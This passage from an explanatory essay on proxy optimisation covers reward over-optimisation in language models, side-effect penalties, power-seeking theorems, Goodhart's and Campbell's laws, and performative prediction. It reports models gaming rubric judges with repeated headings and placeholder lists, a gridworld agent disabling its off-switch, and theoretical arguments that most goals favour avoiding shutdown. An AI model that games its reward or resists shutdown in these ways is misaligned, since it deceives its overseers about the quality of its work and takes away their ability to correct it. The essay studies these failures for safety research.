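An imperfect proxy does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its numbers are wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The paper also lists other patterns researchers have described, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

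### Recent measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. A chooser who may search widely but has few comparisons can't tell which of the unusual answers are good. One who has many comparisons but must stay near the original model can't make full use of them.

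They varied the amount of data, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for each proxy. For their smallest proxies, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that score, log M explained 99.0 percent, and a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. The slow growth is therefore more certain than its exact form. Over that range, M grows 500-fold while √log M rises by about 40 percent.

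Many developers now train on rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model checks for each answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and graded it every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. If the stronger judge had only been harsher by a fixed amount, its score would have kept rising too. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

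The effect has also appeared in a deployed product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model. The reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent. Yet in a live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent with version 12, whereas the previous version had raised it by 18.2 percent. Engagement is itself a proxy, so the test doesn't show whether users were better off with either version.

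Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate a judge that misapplies the criteria from criteria that leave something out, which the previous three studies don't do. They trained models with a weak or a strong judge and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training, but with the strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

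But better judging didn't solve the second problem. Even after training with the strong judge, panel models that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. This is the closest of these experiments to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, though the qualities the rubrics left out declined without reaching any lower bound. The evidence for the mechanism is correlational. Answers that met the rewarded criteria tended to be longer and make more claims, and judges without a rubric gave those answers lower marks.

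## When pursuing the objective closes some options and opens others

In the happiness and beauty example, the same states stay feasible throughout, so anyone who dislikes the result at (4.25, 0) can return to (4, 2). Many real choices can't be reversed. A town that drains a marsh can't decide next year to keep it, and a measure of this year's income doesn't include the loss of that option.

### Irreversible choices

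Suppose a landowner can develop a marsh now or keep it. Development is irreversible and pays 4 now and 5 later. Keeping the marsh pays nothing now. Later, the marsh will prove to be worth 16 if it protects the nearby town from floods and 0 if it doesn't, with equal chances. If she has kept it, she can still develop it then and earn 5.

| Plan | Now | Later, if the marsh stops floods | Later, if it doesn't | Average total |
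|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Keep it whatever happens | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Keep it, then decide | 0 | 16 | 5 | 10.5 |

Developing the marsh is worth 9. Waiting is worth 8 if she has to fix the whole plan today, but 10.5 if she counts the choice she will have later, so waiting is better once that choice is included. The 2.5 difference between the two values of waiting is the option value of keeping the marsh. All of it comes from the case where the marsh proves worthless and she develops it after all.

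Option value depends on learning something before the later decision. If the news about floods came only after her second decision, she would keep the marsh in both cases and average 8. The case for waiting also depends on development being irreversible. If she could restore the marsh for free, she would develop it at once, collect 4, and then choose with full knowledge, for an average of 14.5.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* both made this argument in 1974. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the landowner cares only about averages. Henry showed that replacing an uncertain value with its average biases the choice towards the irreversible option. If the landowner treats the marsh as certain to be worth 8, developing looks better. In this example, this shortcut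 gives the wrong answer whenever development pays between 3 and 5.5 in the first period.

People can also want options because they don't know what they will want later. David Kreps studied this in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), which models people who rank menus before choosing from them. Suppose a diner will be in one of two equally likely moods. In the first, steak is worth 10 to her and fish 4. In the second, steak is worth 2 and fish 8. A restaurant that serves only steak is worth 6 to her on average, and so is one that serves only fish, but one that serves both is worth 9 because she can order the dish that suits her mood.

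Kreps proved a converse for anyone whose rankings of menus meet two conditions. She never ranks a menu below a shorter version of itself, and if adding certain dishes to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a longer version of that menu doesn't either. Her rankings then look as though she scored each menu by finding the value of its best dish under each of her possible future tastes and adding up those values. The first condition excludes a dieter who prefers a menu without cake to the same menu with cake.

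### Penalties for closing options

Like the landowner, engineers who deploy an AI system may learn later that they wrote the wrong reward function. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes the process as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct it. Correcting the reward function can redirect a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but it won't repair a machine the robot broke on the way.

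One response is to subtract a penalty from the reward for changing the world too much:

task reward − β × (distance from a baseline).

The baseline is a state to compare against, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A simple penalty measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But one irreversible action already incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

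Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(s; x) measure how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and something in between if the trip takes time. For a current state s and a baseline s′, the relative reachability penalty is the average, over all states x, of

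max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The penalty counts only losses, because the formula replaces negative differences with zero. If time doesn't matter and an action makes half of all states unreachable, the penalty is 0.5.

"Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" tests penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. A simple penalty applies when the agent can no longer return to its starting state, while relative reachability penalises the agent more when it makes more states unreachable. In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one pushes it aside. The agent cannot restore the exact starting position after either push, so the simple penalty is the same for both routes, and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability it took the longer one, because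 a box stuck in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designers give the agent some auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the most the agent could earn on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

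R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The penalty grows with how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue the other goals, whether for better or worse, and λ sets the overall level of caution.

The auxiliary rewards in the experiments were random numbers attached to states, with no information about crates or people. An ordinary learner pushed a crate into a corner and bumped into a pacing human. An agent with the penalty and an accurate model of its world avoided both and passed three other tests, and five random rewards were enough to achieve this. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, so protecting the agent's ability to achieve arbitrary goals also protects its ability to achieve the one the designers should have written.

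Too large a penalty can stop the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can earn no more auxiliary reward. The penalty fraction is then exactly 1, and finishing is worth 1 − λ. This is negative when λ is above 1, and the agent never finished at those values.

### Choosing a baseline

Most of the known failures come from the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
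|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the beginning | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | It rescues a vase from the belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It spills coffee in a car that would crash anyway if it stopped steering |

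The sushi agent interferes because eating is irreversible, and a penalty that uses the starting-state baseline counts the diner's irreversible acts as well as the agent's. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is interference. With the starting-state baseline, agents using the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both scored 0, so penalties meant for safety caused the interference.

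The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so the inaction baseline penalises the agent at every step while the vase is intact. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive to break the vase by penalising each action only once. Krakovna and colleagues use a thought experiment, the coffee example, to show a remaining flaw in the stepwise baseline. When the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so almost any other damage looks harmless by comparison. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but someone would have to work out such a default for each task.

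The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. If it waits at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so under the formula, waiting hardly reduces the reward it could get. In the experiments, each step counts for 0.4 percent less than the one before, so disabling the switch at once brings a penalty of 1 before scaling. The penalty would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down. An agent that learned without a model of its world disabled the switch for this reason. The version that passed simulated several further steps of inaction after each choice.

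Attainable utility penalises gains as well as losses because a robot that avoids shutdown can do more than one that accepts it, so penalising losses alone doesn't discourage the robot from avoiding shutdown. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test when it penalised only losses. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also impede useful changes.

Both methods measure what the agent can still do, so they may not penalise it much for taking options away from others. For example, a robot that locks a gate and keeps the key can still go everywhere, but everyone else is shut out. The exact version of relative reachability also needs a value for every pair of states, which means a million values for a world of a thousand states. This makes it impractical beyond gridworlds.

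### Options nobody considered

An optimiser can also reach options that people had not considered when they wrote the measure. Suppose designers want people to be happy and tell an AI system to produce smiles. They think of jokes, which score 5 for both smiles and happiness, and good medicine, which scores 8 for both. For these two options, smiles match happiness exactly. A more capable system finds a third option, turning all available matter into microscopic smiling faces, which scores a million for smiles and does terrible harm.

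Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this an unforeseen maximum. The measure and the scores of the first two options are unchanged. The designers judged the measure by the highest-scoring option they could think of, but the system searched a longer list. This problem can arise even when smiles and happiness don't compete for a budget, unlike the measured and unmentioned features in the previous section.

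Yudkowsky's other example comes from a 2009 talk by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding an AI for finding better ways to compress its sensory data. Schmidhuber expected this to produce science and art, since a good theory summarises many observations. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could instead build devices that encrypt very regular data and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key appeared and then compress almost to nothing, so the AI could earn the reward repeatedly without learning anything about the world.

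Testing a weaker system may not reveal the problem, because it can't yet find or carry out the bad option. If someone notices the option and bans it, the system may just choose the next-highest-scoring one, which is often similar.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that advanced systems will fail this badly. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would act like the AI in a scenario of Stuart Russell's, which is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours for use in trials. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a system can understand more than the literal instruction, but it is weaker evidence about what a system does after long training on a score. The science model that Yang and colleagues trained on rubrics came to write repeated headings and placeholder lists, and it seems unlikely that this happened because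 the model failed to understand what readers want.

A more capable agent can have more options even when the world stays the same. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that can go left, where two outcomes are easy to reach, or right, where there are three outcomes. Two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two, so in practice it has more options on the left. An agent that can work out the whole problem has more on the right. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the average value obtained is 0.5 for an agent that acts at random, 0.75 for one that knows three of the five outcomes, and 0.83 for one that knows all five.

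### Why many goals favour having options

Money, time and staying alive are useful for most goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will therefore pursue some of the same means. Turner and colleagues proved a version of it by counting reward functions.

Suppose a player in Pac-Man, ignoring the game's usual scoring, can either be killed by a ghost now or survive and finish with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a piece of fruit gets it in the other four, so survival is best for twice as many goals as death.

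The proof of the general result swaps rewards between states. Suppose the set of possible futures after one action contains a relabelled copy of the futures after a second action. Whenever a reward function favours the second action, exchanging the rewards of matching states gives one that favours the first. So among all the ways to rearrange any reward function's rewards across states, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second, leaving out ties. The theorems use "most reward functions" only in this sense.

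Exact copies are rare, but a looser condition is enough for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. This condition compares the places where the agent could settle. A game-over screen is one such place, and Pac-Man can reach thousands of others by staying alive. Engineers often represent shutdown the same way, as a single state with no exit, so most reward functions in such a model favour avoiding it.

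The paper also defines POWER, the average, over possible reward functions, of the best future the agent could obtain from a given state. This is Kreps's formula for menus, with reward functions in place of tastes. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent is patient, a state with one place to settle has a POWER of 1/2. With two places it is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4.

The best action doesn't always lead to more POWER. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3. Yet north-east is the better first move for two-thirds of random reward functions, because the northern route is a detour under those functions.

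These proofs concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement of optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some rearrangement of its settings turns every case where it favours A into one where it favours B. If n such rearrangements exist and never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

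Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player searches a temple for treasure. Suppose an algorithm can learn to collect either a key in the first room or a sword several rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves the first room whatever the rewards are, so this tendency doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, because part of what makes an algorithm good is that people can direct it to many tasks.

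The paper's condition is so broad that even an agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random meets it. This agent survives two times in three without trying to, so "seek" in the paper's title describes how often something happens across settings and doesn't imply a motive.

### What a count of goals leaves open

These theorems help predict the behaviour of real systems only if the count is evidence of which goals those systems will have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, since designers try to write good reward functions and don't draw them at random. Thorstad develops the objection with the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Once his options also include blackmail and murder, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime. But his upbringing shaped his values, and they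 weren't picked at random from the rearrangements, so a longer list of crimes doesn't make him more dangerous.

This works best for choices that training has shaped. Similarly, a good upbringing is usually enough to explain why a man doesn't rob old ladies, without a theorem. Designers have less reason to expect the system's goals to favour the outcome they want in choices they never thought about, and there the count may be a reasonable first guess.

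Thorstad's Dreamland example raises a different problem. Suppose an agent can reach three ordinary places and a single shutdown state. Engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of 97 connected states in which the agent only counts sheep. It can move between these states or stay in one, but it can never leave Dreamland. If each state's reward is an independent random number from the same range, the best state is in Dreamland 97 percent of the time, so most patient agents would choose what is in effect shutdown. If we accept this result, adding such states is an easy fix for the danger. We could object that 97 ways of counting sheep are really one option, but then we can no longer rely on the simple count of states that made shutdown unattractive.

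This is the earlier problem of how finely to describe the options. Turner and Tadepalli's version partly solves it, because it counts only rearrangements that stay within a set of settings one considers possible. If that set contains only reward functions that treat all the sheep alike, the swaps that favoured Dreamland are excluded. But the theorem doesn't determine which settings belong in the set.

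Thorstad also argues that even a strong tendency to avoid shutdown falls well short of a tendency to disempower humanity. He reports Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close some of an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited form of instrumental convergence. It finds that power, under several formal definitions, is useful for many goals, but that this usefulness is more likely to predict an agent's behaviour when the agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

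A further difficulty is that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner himself argues that a trained policy needn't pursue reward. Reward shapes a system during training, but the trained system may have a different goal or no clear goal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore call it speculation that changing the reward would change the goals a capable agent learns. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Turner called maximising an objective an unnatural frame for producing the alignment properties people want, a view he attributed partly to the theorems.

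### Rewarding options directly

If options are so widely useful, an engineer might reward an agent for having them. One such reward is empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next n actions and the state it ends up in. It measures how much the agent's choice of actions can determine the result. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n actions, so eight reachable states give three bits.

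An agent's empowerment depends on the number of steps ahead, n, over which it is measured. In a small example by Turner and colleagues, it alternates between one value for odd n and another for even n, however large n gets. Empowerment also does not depend on which states are reachable. In an example by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent destroys a vase but gains some other possibility, and its empowerment is unchanged if the total number of reachable states stays the same.

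It also matters whose options the agent increases. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that reduced a human player's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while those that increased it were helpful.

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), by the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, reaches a similar count from three conditions for ranking menus by the freedom they offer. All menus with one item offer the same freedom, a menu with two items offers more than a menu with one, and adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which offers more. Each condition sounds reasonable, but together they imply that the freedom a menu offers depends only on how many items it has.

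Pattanaik and Xu saw the difficulty. By the first condition, someone who can travel only by train has as much freedom as someone who can travel only in a blue car. If both are also offered a red car, they are still equally free by the third condition, although the first can now choose between a train and a car and the second can choose only the car's colour. A shop could likewise raise its score by stocking the same kettle in forty colours.

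Weighting the options by how different or how good they are avoids the absurd cases, but someone has to choose the weights. An agent that maximises its open options also has little reason to use them. For example, it would score well by staying at a crossroads forever, because taking any road would move it further from some of the others.

The landowner has two options if she keeps the marsh and none if she develops it. If she chose by counting options, she would wait, which is the right choice when development pays 4 now. If it paid 7 now, developing would be worth 12 and waiting only 10.5, but she would still wait because the number of options would be the same.

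## When people respond to being measured or predicted

Forecasting a marsh's value does not change it, but people often change their behaviour once they know which number matters. Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when several governments tried to reduce inflation by controlling the quantity of money.

### British money after 1971

In the 1960s, the amount of money that people and companies held in Britain followed incomes, prices and interest rates fairly closely. The Bank of England tracked two main totals. M1 consisted of cash and current accounts. M3 also included deposits that earned interest, including companies' large "wholesale" deposits. If this relation held for M3, the Bank could work out which interest rate would produce the growth in money it wanted. One of its economists concluded in 1972 that equations describing such relations were accurate enough to guide policy.

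The banks had not competed during those years because the authorities capped their lending and a cartel of the big banks fixed the interest rates they paid and charged. A reform called Competition and Credit Control ended both the caps and the cartel in September 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

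Hacche measured how badly the old relation had failed in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank of England paper. He fitted equations to data from late 1963 to autumn 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than its equation predicted in nine of the ten, and in eight of those the miss was more than twice the equation's usual error. The equation for M1 missed by that much only twice. Over the whole period, M1 rose by about 20 percent, M3 by about 75 percent and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100 percent.

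Hacche blamed the reform. Once the cartel had gone, the big banks began bidding for large deposits, so companies had a new reason to hold them. At times a company could borrow from one bank and deposit the money with another at a profit, which increased M3 without anyone buying anything. Nobody could have predicted this from the old data, because the cartel had kept the gap between lending and deposit rates constant, leaving no variation from which to estimate its effect. One of the Bank's remedies made the problem worse. It required banks to lodge "special deposits" with it, to leave them short of funds, and they responded by bidding harder for deposits.

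This was the background to Goodhart's remark in Sydney in 1975. In his encyclopedia entry on the law, Goodhart recalls that by then such relations had broken down in many countries, and that the breakdown seemed worst in whichever total each country had chosen to target. He admits that he had only limited observations and no deeper analysis. He also repeats a line credited to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

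The British case fits Goodhart's law imperfectly. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) dates the first published targets to 1976, so the relation that failed after 1971 was one the Bank hoped to use for control but had not yet made an official target. M3 may also have failed simply because it included the deposits that banks had started bidding for, while M1 didn't. Goodhart had argued inside the Bank before the reform for paying more attention to M1 for this reason. Canada's money totals behaved much the same way after it abolished its banking cartel in 1967. I think the episode is good evidence that a change of policy can destroy a regularity, but weaker evidence that choosing a number as a target is enough to do so.

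The government nevertheless chose M3 for its first published target, and soon replaced it with a version limited to sterling. Hotson, who worked at the Bank then, reports that a 1977 internal note found no simple equation for M3, and that further deregulation in the early 1980s disrupted the forecasts of the more elaborate model his colleagues built. Their most robust equation linked banknotes to consumer spending. The Bank used it to decide how many notes to print, not to steer the economy.

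### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason for failures like this one. The numbers in an economic equation summarise decisions that people made under the policies of the time. People take policy into account when they decide, so a new policy can change the numbers. An equation that fitted the past perfectly may therefore be useless for predicting a new policy's effects.

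The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that, in percent,

unemployment = 6 − (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose that for many years people expect inflation of 2 percent, while actual inflation varies between 1 and 3 percent and unemployment between 7 and 5 percent. A statistician with no data on expectations finds that unemployment equalled 8 minus inflation in every year on record. The government therefore aims for 5 percent inflation to get unemployment down to 3 percent. This works at first. Then workers and firms come to expect 5 percent inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment goes back to 6 percent while inflation stays at 5.

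The first equation holds throughout, so the statistician's mistake was to leave out expected inflation. Lucas advised building models from things that a change of policy doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This resembles the repair for the polite guest, whose choices looked consistent once the description included the last apple. Both repairs require someone to know what is missing. Hacche's equations for M3 improved when he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, a new kind of wholesale deposit, but this didn't account for all of the earlier errors.

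Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is somewhat more general. The people who set a target respond to it too. They want to announce that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore signs that someone is manipulating the figures.

### Campbell's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view from studying social programmes. Campbell's law, which he set out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, teaching contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to their pupils' test scores taught the children the answers to questions on the test.

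Campbell also discussed the share of crimes that police forces "clear" by finding a culprit. A detective can raise this figure by offering a burglar leniency in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The figure then exaggerates how many crimes the police have solved. Trying to raise it also changes how the police treat offenders, because the burglar with the most crimes to confess has the most to offer in return for leniency. Campbell's law adds this second effect to Goodhart's law.

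In each of these cases the regularity depended on how people behaved, and the policy changed that behaviour. M3 followed incomes as long as banks didn't compete for deposits. Inflation went with low unemployment as long as people expected inflation of 2 percent. Test scores reflected what children knew as long as their teachers weren't drilling them on the questions. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The companies that borrowed in order to deposit were only taking the best terms on offer.

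### Forecasts that come true

A forecast can have these effects even when nobody attaches a reward to it. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so turn out wrong.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this doesn't always follow. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when she looks sure to win, so that

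her share of the vote = 0.7 − 0.4 × (the published forecast).

If a pollster forecasts that a candidate will get 60 percent of the vote, she gets 46. If he forecasts 50 percent, she gets 50, and the forecast comes true although it affected the result. For the general case, Simon plots the forecast along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side. If the line showing the outcome of each forecast runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge, it must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

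The argument that a correct forecast exists assumes that a candidate's vote share changes continuously with the published forecast. If she gets 60 percent whenever the forecast is below 50, and 40 percent whenever it is 50 or more, then no forecast is correct. Even when a correct forecast exists, publishing it doesn't necessarily do any good. For example, a forecast of a bank run may come true because depositors read it.

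### Performative prediction

Predictive models often work well at launch and then get worse as the data change, so engineers usually retrain them on newer data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory for cases where the model itself causes the change. For example, a bank may charge a borrower a higher interest rate because its model rates her as risky, and the higher rate makes her more likely to default.

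Write θ for the settings of the model and z for a single case, such as a borrower together with whether she repaid. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is a penalty for predicting that case badly, so lower is better. The new ingredient is the distribution map D(θ), the population of cases that appears once model θ is in use. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the population it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

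The settings θ appear in both the predictions and the population in this formula, so there are two senses in which a model can be good. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the population this model brings about. In the earlier notation, an option a is stable if it scores highest by mₐ, the measure that holds after a is chosen. It is optimal if mₐ(a) is higher than the score any other option would get by the measure that option brings about.

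Engineers can check for stability by retraining on data collected while the model is running. If the retrained model is no better, the old one was stable. Checking for optimality is harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it requires knowing how well every other model would do on the data that its own use would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. A stable model always looks best on the data it generates, though using another model might give better results.

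### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a label x, which is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts a chance of heads of 1/2 + θx, and the true chance is

1/2 + (μ + εθ)x.

Here μ is the bias the coin would have without the forecast, and ε is how strongly the bias responds to the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0.

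Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.3. The average loss is the randomness of the toss plus the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. For a true chance p, the randomness is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and shrinks as the coin becomes more lopsided. The table shows only tosses labelled 1, since those labelled −1 mirror them.

| Model | Forecast | True chance | Loss from randomness | Loss from inaccuracy | Total |
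|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the response, θ = 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.2331 | 0.0009 | 0.2340 |
| Stable, θ = 0.143 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.2250 |

The stable model's forecast matches the coin's true chance. The optimal model forecasts 75 percent when the true chance is 67.5 percent, but it has the lower loss because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. In general, the loss is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The stable model is at θ = μ/(1 − ε), so the two models coincide only if ε is zero.

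An engineer who launched the optimal model and then looked at the data would conclude that the model was overconfident. Retraining would give θ = 0.175, then 0.1525, and eventually the stable value of 0.143. Each correction looks like an improvement when measured on the latest data, but the final loss is higher than the initial loss.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of reducing the loss: learning, which means predicting the present population better, and steering, which means moving the population to where prediction is easier. Suppose the engineer replaces the stable model with the optimal one. The new model would increase the loss on the existing tosses by about 0.0115, but the coin's response would then reduce it by about 0.0161, for a net reduction of about 0.0046.

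If the coin stands for borrowers and heads for default, the optimal model makes the risky group default 67.5 percent of the time instead of 64.3. It also makes the safe group default less, 32.5 percent instead of 35.7. The loss counts both changes as gains because both make defaults easier to predict. (The same incentive is more worrying when a system acts on its users repeatedly and training rewards it for changing them.)

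Steering the outcome doesn't always improve a forecast's accuracy. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an app that forecasts journey times. Suppose a route takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain adds 12, and each minute by which the forecast exceeds 30 shortens the trip by half a minute because some drivers go another way. If the app forecasts 42 minutes on wet days, the trip takes 36. If it then forecasts 36, the trip takes 39, and repeated corrections settle at 38, where the forecast is right. This stable forecast is also optimal, because the example has no randomness for steering to remove and the forecast has no error left to reduce.

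### When retraining settles down

The journey forecasts settle because each correction is half the size of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which uses three quantities.

Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the population moves when the model's settings change, to at most ε times the distance the settings move. The earth mover's distance measures the population's movement as the smallest average distance the cases must shift to turn one population into the other. Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the cases or the settings change. Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, so a high γ means a sharply defined best model.

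Now suppose two models differ by a distance d, and an engineer retrains each on the population it produces. Those populations differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, the retrained models differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. If

ε < γ/β,

this is smaller than d, and every round of retraining brings the models closer together. They converge on a single stable model from any starting point. When εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of what it was.

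Dropping any one of the conditions can stop retraining from converging. In one counterexample, the model forecasts a single number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Each retrained model fits the last outcome perfectly and so causes the opposite one, which makes the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. No stable model exists. The optimal forecast is 1/2, which always misses the outcome by 1/2, while every other forecast misses by more.

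Under the same theory, if the loss also changes by at most L when a case moves by one unit, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. Ordinary retraining therefore ends up close to the best achievable model when people respond only weakly, but a stable model may be a poor choice when they respond strongly.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that γ/β is also a sharp threshold for gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that engineers use to train most models. In their experiments, launching a new version after every adjustment generally worked better when the population responded weakly, and waiting for several adjustments between launches worked better when it responded strongly.

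### Stability without conditions on the response

Real responses often involve jumps. Some American schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can change whether a pupil gets help. Sensitivity isn't finite at such a jump, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

When people respond strongly to a model, a stable model can be hard to compute even if their response has no jumps. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a population that shifts in proportion to the model's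 settings.

Both difficulties concern a single model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) instead lets the engineer choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces. The paper proves that an approximately stable mixture always exists, however people respond, and that many ordinary learning methods find one. These methods need only have "no regret", meaning that over time their average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

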